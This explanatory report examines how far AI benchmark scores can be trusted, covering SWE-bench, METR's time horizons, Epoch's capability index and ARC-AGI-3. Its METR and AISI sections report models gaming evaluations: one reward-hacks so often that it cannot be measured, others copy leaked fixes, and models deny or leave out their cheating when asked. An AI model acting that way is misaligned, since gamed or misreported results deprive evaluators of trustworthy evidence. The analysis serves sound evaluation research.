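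Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of flagged Verified items, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. 61% of them passed, which would raise the 30 best entries on the Verified leaderboard by 33 to 60 items each, or up to 12 percentage points. The looser tests probably accepted some bad patches. When the researchers required the model to loosen tests on items that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. They also cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests because the original ones can accept bad patches. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the same 30 entries, and every entry changed rank.

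The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmark. In mid-June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from a project's history. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a newer set of 113 programming tasks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

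Even on one benchmark, the scaffold can determine which of two similar models scores higher. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect could be even larger in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one scaffold and 28.3% with another on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of the original items. Epoch AI recommends using the same scaffold for all models when comparing them, and using products such as Claude Code to find out the most that current AI can do.

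Companies usually advertise scores from scaffolds they chose themselves, which makes it harder to measure progress over time as well as to rank models. Verified's top score rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it, less than a change of scaffold can add. Pro's top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, but the test conditions changed as well as the models. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Pro launched and 41.8% in Scale's later table, for which Scale let most models take up to 250 steps with no cost limit. So nearly a third of the 57-point rise came without a new model. The 80.3% came from Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's comparison page.

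### Whether coding ability rose too

Models almost certainly got better at this kind of programming. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 17.8%, on Pro's private items, whose code is not on the internet. Wombatech gives 47.1% for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Leaked fixes are unlikely to explain that gain, though looser limits may account for part of it, and private items can have faulty tests too. METR's maintainers also preferred the newest model's work to the oldest's, although the improvement in minutes was much smaller than the tests had measured.

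All the replacements have faults. A quality check in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) passed 110 of DeepSWE's 113 items but only 461 of Pro's 731. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the same 113 items have instructions that leave out something a solution needs, even though DeepSWE's makers wrote them for the benchmark. The two audits used different criteria, and their counts of faulty DeepSWE items, 3 and 29, differ so much that a single audit can't settle whether a test is free of faults.

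### An audit trail for every score

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Each score would come with details of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a score for that part alone.

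Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each item, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores without the faulty items. Companies also know more about leaks than readers can tell from their headline scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's Pro score, and Anthropic attached a similar footnote to Claude Opus 4.7.

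The proposal looks feasible. Dan and colleagues counted Pro's faults by type and explained the repairs in their paper, which covers much of what Ganhotra asks for. Their engineers' review took 404 hours, or about half an hour for each of the 731 original items. An audit trail would not close the gap METR found, because a patch can pass a fair test and still be code that nobody wants to maintain.

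Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, where it would be harder to enforce. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not disclose what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. An audit trail would at least describe the test, but as with other private benchmarks, outsiders would have to trust the company that owns it.

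## METR's time horizon: models that cheat on the test

Engineers measured how much one model gained from copying fixes on SWE-bench Pro by blocking GitHub and running the test again. METR had a harder problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Sol's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

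### How METR computes a horizon

These hours are time horizons, measured in human working time. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, so that it could compare models released years apart. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Since 2019, the best models' horizon has doubled about every 196 days. The chart of this growth became famous. The time horizon has become a target too, because AI companies "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

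The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times each task by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. When METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

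Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. The curve through both points has β = 1 and h = 2 hours. METR fits the same kind of curve to results from 228 tasks, choosing the h and β that make those results most probable. A 2-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish such tasks much faster.

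Because the horizon comes from a fitted curve, better results on short tasks can lower it. When METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

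METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. Its standard rule is to mark such runs as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
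| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, so METR had to extrapolate the two higher figures from shorter tasks.

The invented example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose that in 100 attempts at 8-hour tasks, the model succeeds without cheating in 20, fails without cheating in 40 and cheats in 40. On the 30-minute tasks it never cheats and still passes 80%.

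| Runs with cheating | Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | 2 hours |
| Discarded | 33% | 3.2 hours |
| Count as successes | 60% | 25 hours |

In the last row, the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, so the curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than any in the test. There are no results at that length, so the crossing point depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

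Discarding the cheating runs is fair only if the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of them, so discarding them removes failures and makes the horizon too long. The problem is worse if the model cheats in every attempt at a task, because the whole task is then excluded. This happened to several of the long tasks that could have been most informative about Sol.

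METR's standard rule can instead underestimate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR also has to find the cheating, because any it misses still counts as a success. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

It is right to count these runs as failures for someone who wants work done, because the model did not do the task. However, 11.3 hours may understate what Sol is able to do, which METR also needed to know because it was judging whether Sol could fully automate AI research. METR concluded that Sol could not, and that it was not far ahead of its rivals. But it based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published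 summary, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

The models' ranking is as uncertain as their time horizons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, it would be well ahead of Opus 4.6. The problem may also have grown quickly. An AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives an earlier OpenAI model 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts. If that is right, the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of about 2 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for Sol.

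### How widely models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break those rules in some runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. AISI used a language model to search the records of the runs and treats its rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some attempts.

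These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI also reads the records by hand before it publishes any capability result, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised one. Asking the models whether they cheated is unreliable. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules.

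The tests themselves often make cheating possible. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit by Berkeley researchers, reports at least one major flaw in each of the ten widely used agent benchmarks it examined.

New questions remove the advantage a model gets from leaked answers, but they may not stop this kind of cheating. A model that can find flaws in a grader may do so even on a secret task, and new tasks with the same kind of grader may have the same flaws. Finding them takes some of the skills that METR's tasks are meant to measure, such as reading unfamiliar code and noticing how a system can fail. The error may therefore grow with capability (a positive c in the earlier formula for normal errors), whereas leaked answers can add little to the best models' scores, as on GSM8K. A time horizon also has no upper limit, unlike a percentage, so its error could have a heavy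 tail.

AISI's results only partly support this. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt cheating more often, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. But stronger models could succeed more often with the same number of attempts, or cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so a fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to hide it.

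### Witkin's objections and METR's replies

Critics also dispute what the horizon measures when models don't cheat. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the original 2025 version on three main grounds: the tasks, the people who set the human times, and leaks. Software scores every task, nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. In the main source of longer tasks, almost all the tasks took people between a minute and five hours.

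METR based its human times on about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people in its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly, but it also offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest.

One of the original study's main authors concedes much of this in a note for METR (2026). He doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software.

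But he defends the long-run trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time, but task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated human times for the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, that would account for only 1.6 of those doublings and would lengthen the doubling time from 196 days to about 223.

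This defence is weaker for recent progress. The time horizon doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), and if the later figure were three times too high, 1.6 of those doublings would disappear. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

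*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis posted on LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), largely supports METR's defence. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. METR's own check suggests the horizons may instead be too long, because the longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Correcting for that might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Neither analysis establishes whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time.

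Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main set's tasks had solutions on the internet. METR later recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks whose text and solutions it had published itself. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the optimisation problems among them. The check does not cover tasks whose solutions other people had put online.

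Developers can also train models on this kind of task without seeing METR's. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and that most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which companies already train for. METR's author accepts the general point. Companies can use reinforcement learning on any task that software can grade, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than theirs to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance.

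### A new set of tasks

By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

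*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the new figures, which are a horizon of about a working week for models including GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the 270 hours for Sol was probably far too high, since Astra is newer and stronger. However, the two sets of tasks differ.

Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but they do not stop models from cheating. Having people judge the results avoids flaws in grading software but makes scoring slower and more subjective. The objection about realism also remains. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published around the same time, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google.

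## The Epoch Capabilities Index: combining many tests into one measure

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model. Unlike METR's scale, the index doesn't require timing people on tasks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper and employs two of its five authors, though Epoch describes the index itself as independent.

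### Joining an old test to a new one

Most models have taken only a few of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average of whatever scores exist would favour old models that took only easy tests. Instead, they assume that every score follows an S-curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope for how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. This is the Rasch model from the Stanford audit with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, without using release dates or figures for computing power.

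An invented example shows how this links a saturated test to a new one. Three models have each taken at least one of the tests, but only the middle model has taken both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| Late | – | 73% |

The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so we set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as Ho and colleagues do with WinoGrande, a test of common sense. We also assume for now that the new test has a slope of 1. The early model's 50% on the old test then means a capability of 0, and the middle model's 88% means 2. The middle model gets 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. The late model's 73% on the new test puts its capability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. This places the early and late models on the same scale,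 even though they never took the same test.

The result depends on the assumed slope. If the new test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 3 and the late model's capability only 3.5, which would halve its lead over the middle model. To estimate the slope, Epoch needs several models that took both tests, preferably with middling scores. The early model would help little because its expected scores on the new test are too close to tell the slopes apart: 1.8% with the original slope and 0.2% with a slope of 2. Few models do well on the newest tests yet, so Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated those tests' difficulty for the same reason.

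Saturated tests give imprecise estimates too. A model with a capability of 6 would beat the late model by 15 points on the new test, but by only 0.4 points on the old one. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the statistical model to estimate a future system's ECI from a single hypothetical score. A score of 95% gives an ECI of 176 ± 4, while a lower score gives 161.6 ± 0.75.

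The S-curve is a simplification. It runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, and faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100%. It still fits fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounts for 71% of the variation on average.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of about 126 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) a score of 167. The leading score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

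Ho and colleagues looked for a point where progress sped up by fitting two straight lines to the record-setting models and using software to choose where the lines met. They met in April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of the factor of 2 that the researchers had set for detecting an acceleration. The method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average when tested on simulated data in which progress never changed speed.

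The acceleration is more believable because METR's time horizon, which uses different tasks, also began to rise faster in 2024. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. But developers were also training their models more on test-like tasks in this period, as the GSM8K studies found, and the index doesn't separate the resulting gains from other progress.

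Epoch says that an ECI value is meaningful only when compared with other models' values. For example, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142, and Epoch reports that it scored 78% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. A specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field. A model's ECI can also change slightly without any new result for that model, because Epoch refits the whole scale whenever it adds new scores.

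### Evidence for a common factor

One number can summarise a model only if the same models tend to do well on different tests. Epoch AI found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers usually measure this agreement with principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best sum for what remains, and so on. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

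(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With five tests, the share is 90% when r is 0.875 and 60% when r is 0.5. It is still 20% when r is 0, and this minimum falls as tests are added, so a share of 50% is more impressive for forty tests than for four.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this analysis to open models that had not been trained as chatbots. The first component was close to an average of all eight tests, while the second and third emphasised reasoning and programming. Other researchers used factor analysis, a related method borrowed from research on human intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three, which it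 named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the first component over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the ECI's data for benchmarks made since 2023.

| Study | Data | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 tests | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
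| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues | The HELM leaderboard | Three factors together 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | First component 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 models, 4 tests | First component 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 models, 4 tests | First component 64% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | First component about half |

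For comparison, a general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on intelligence tests. But the *ADELE technical blog* points out that the shares for language models depend heavily on which models and tests the researchers chose. If a sample runs from very weak to very strong models, scores on any set of tests will correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about samples that span long periods, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The fall from 92% to 64% in Krakauer's data could mean that models have become more specialised. Krakauer interprets it that way, but he calls the result descriptive because it rests on so few models.

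Epoch's second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models with high values on it tended to do well on tasks where a model acts on a computer and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The ECI's errors follow the same pattern. It underestimates several Claude models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and overestimates their scores on a test of recognising places from pictures. A single number therefore misses real differences between companies' models, but these are much smaller than the differences it captures.

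### Capability, size or preparation

Model size accounts for much of the common factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. All three of Burnell and colleagues' factors also correlate positively with model size (0.49 to 0.70). In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues linked model size to about 40% of the variation in scores among over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

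The factor may still reflect real ability, because larger models may really be better at nearly everything. But if it were only a stand-in for size, it couldn't show which of two equally large models is better. Newer models do reach a given ECI with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that the power needed falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no change to fiftyfold. But practice for the tests would produce the same pattern, and it explained most of the newer models' lead at equal computing power on MMLU and GSM8K.

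Preparation could also produce a common factor by itself. Krakauer notes that developers train on overlapping text from the internet and optimise for benchmarks they know, which has no parallel in intelligence testing. A company that works separately on mathematics, coding and science questions will raise all three scores together, even if progress in one does nothing for the others. Epoch's post calls this the "contingent" explanation and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves everything. Both predict roughly the same benchmark scores, but they predict different results on tasks that developers have not prepared for. The post suggests testing whether an unusual benchmark that has not leaked also follows the general factor, but outsiders don't know which tasks are unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

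The train-before-test experiment provides some evidence that preparation is not the main cause of the common factor. If unequal practice had created the factor, giving all models the same practice should have weakened it, but the factor became stronger. However, those models varied enormously in size, so the result is better evidence for a factor based on size than for one that separates today's leading models.

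### Separating capability from size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) tries to separate these influences statistically. Ordinary factor models leave out model size, so their main factor tends to become a measure of size. Ruan and colleagues' method links capability to computing power but treats every difference in scores as meaningful, ignoring measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities" model, in which size helps predict a language model's capabilities and those capabilities then predict its scores, with some error left over for each test.

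Suppose three models have the same number of parameters. The first scores as expected for its size. The second does better than expected on all ten reasoning tests, and the third on only one. Kearns's method would give the second model a higher estimate of reasoning ability, and would treat most of the third model's advantage as specific to that test. A leak of one test's answers would produce the same pattern of scores as the third model's.

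Kearns fitted the model to Open LLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied language and reasoning tasks. It fitted better than an ordinary factor model once the comparison allowed for complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method, which is evidence that the estimated capabilities extend beyond the tests used to estimate them. But the left-out tasks came from the same collection, so practice on that style of question could raise scores on all of them, and the method would count the gain as capability. Kearns hopes that many measurements will improve the estimate by the law of large numbers, but averaging reduces only the errors that the tests do not share.

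Hardy and colleagues' larger study found a similar structure in the answers to individual questions. Of the six structures they compared, the one that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, though some questions were still more closely related than these factors could explain. After they controlled for size, the account that submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. They warn against attributing this to the submitter itself, because it combines differences in training, documentation and other things. The result does suggest that who made a model, and how, can affect its scores even after correcting for size.

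### When a weak model changes the order of strong ones

Hardt's comparison of benchmarks with elections applies to any index that combines many tests. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five tests. Model A comes first and model B second on three of them, and B comes first and A second on the other two. A's places add up to 7 and B's to 8, so A leads. Then a weak model, C, enters. It comes last on the first three tests but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's total rises to 9 and B's stays at 8, so B takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

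The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid such problems for every possible set of rankings unless it gives up another basic requirement, such as not letting one voter decide everything. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this result to benchmarks by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They measured the problem in 18 existing collections of tests, seven that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They reported that the more the tests in a collection disagreed about the order of models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter, such as adding weak models.

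Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of rankings, whereas real ones follow patterns. They study leaderboards that combine accuracy with speed and length of output. In their simplest favourable pattern, the models can be arranged in a line, say from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The smallest model might rank highest on speed and the largest on accuracy. Ordering each pair of models by the majority of measures then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two others.

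The pattern is common but far from universal. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU, and the pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of those combinations. When they instead ranked 15 models by average place on the world history questions, adding Llama 2, the least accurate model, moved Claude 3 Opus behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

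The ECI uses the size of each score instead of ranks, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Adding a new model can still change a test's estimated difficulty, and therefore other models' ratings. Ho and colleagues also concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. Because the tests mostly agree, such changes should have little effect on the order of models that are far apart. In late 2025, however, the top ten models were within 0.2 units of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about four months of progress, so a different choice of tests could easily have reordered them.

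A fixed set of similar tests would give a steadier ranking but would be easier to game. An index designed to resist gaming will therefore have a somewhat unstable ranking near the top.

### A scale without a natural unit

Nobody can say what quantity one point of ECI measures, unlike an hour, which is the same length at both ends of a time scale. Critics call this the Y-axis problem, because people plot benchmark scores against time and infer from the curve's shape that progress is speeding up or slowing down. On a single benchmark, that shape depends partly on which problems its makers happened to choose. If the same technique solves 60 of 300 problems, a model that learns it gains 20 percentage points at once.

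Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of such clusters if they occur in different places on different benchmarks, but it doesn't supply a unit of capability. Epoch says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. A statistician could replace each capability C with e^C, redraw the curves to match, and fit the scores equally well. Progress that was steady on the old scale would then accelerate on the new one.

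Epoch's comparison of the index with METR's time horizon illustrates this. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. Suppose the best model gains 10 points a year, starting from a horizon of one hour. The horizon is 4 hours after one year and 16 after two. The index rises by the same amount each year, but the horizon grows by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second. The right description of progress depends on what the reader cares about.

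The order of models is the same on both scales, but Ho and colleagues' finding that progress nearly doubled in speed is less secure. Their speed ratio of 1.95 stays the same if Epoch moves the zero or changes the size of a point, but it changes if the scale is stretched more at one end than the other.

Epoch can partly answer the objection by converting points into METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of those horizons, and it accounted for 85% of the variation. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points higher, or 3.4 doublings, which would put it at about 32 hours. This is close to the working week that The Information reported for METR's new tasks. The agreement is encouraging, but it involves only one model and a second-hand figure, and any problems with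 METR's human times also affect the converted horizons.

### Tests in an index become targets

Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for the benchmarks in its index, which then overestimates their models' capabilities. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates the gap between open and proprietary models. Companies can also publish only their best results, so Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes scores from independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. These steps don't correct for models having been trained to do well on the benchmarks.

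The index combines 41 benchmarks, but far fewer of them have much effect on a leading model's rating, so it is easier to game than it looks. On the S-curve, a model's expected score p rises with capability at a rate of αp(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and almost zero near 0% or 100%. One extra point on a test where a model scores 50% therefore raises its rating about five times as much as one on an equally steep test where it scores 95%. A company at the frontier gains most from the few hard tests that still separate the best models, which are also the tests it advertises.

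Another defence is to replace the tests. Artificial Analysis updated its general Intelligence Index, which is separate from its index of coding agents, to version 4.3 on 7 September 2026 and to version 5 by 28 October. Version 5 prompted Lambert (2026) to review the state of benchmarking in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. He thinks developers have a clear but expensive way to raise scores, while nobody has an equally clear way to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

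If an index is an average, scores from before and after a test is replaced aren't comparable. Suppose a model averages 70% over ten tests, including 95% on each of two saturated ones. If two new tests replace those and the model scores 15% on each, its average falls to 54% although the model hasn't changed. The publisher has to rerun older models on the new tests to make them comparable with newer ones. The ECI avoids this problem because it would assign the new tests a high difficulty and leave the model's rating about where it was.

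Both approaches still require choosing which tests to include, and that choice can determine which system ranks first, as it did for Codex and Claude Code. Frequent revision makes it less worthwhile to prepare for particular items, but practice on the same kind of work still helps, and developers can start preparing for new items as soon as the publisher announces them.

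## Fresh tests, unsolved problems and measured work

Rising scores are more convincing when developers could do little to prepare for the test, as with puzzle games they have never seen or mathematical problems that nobody has solved. Studies of professional programmers measure work instead of test results. AI has improved in all three areas, but the gains at work are smaller and harder to measure than the gains in scores.

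### Puzzles designed to resist preparation

The computer scientist François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official score comes from private puzzles, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

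In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reports signs that models had adapted to the format anyway. Models receive the grids as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning on one puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which number stood for which colour. The foundation believes developers had, intentionally or not, trained their models on a great many such puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with software, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these puzzles, few private ones would be unfamiliar to the model.

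The colour code is only weak evidence of practice on that scale. It shows that the model had seen ARC material, some of which has been public since 2019, but not how many points that added.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation considered including it only if at least two of them finished it. The often-quoted statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so practising on the public games should help less.

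The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries one fifteenth of the weight, so a model that finished only the easy first level of every game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

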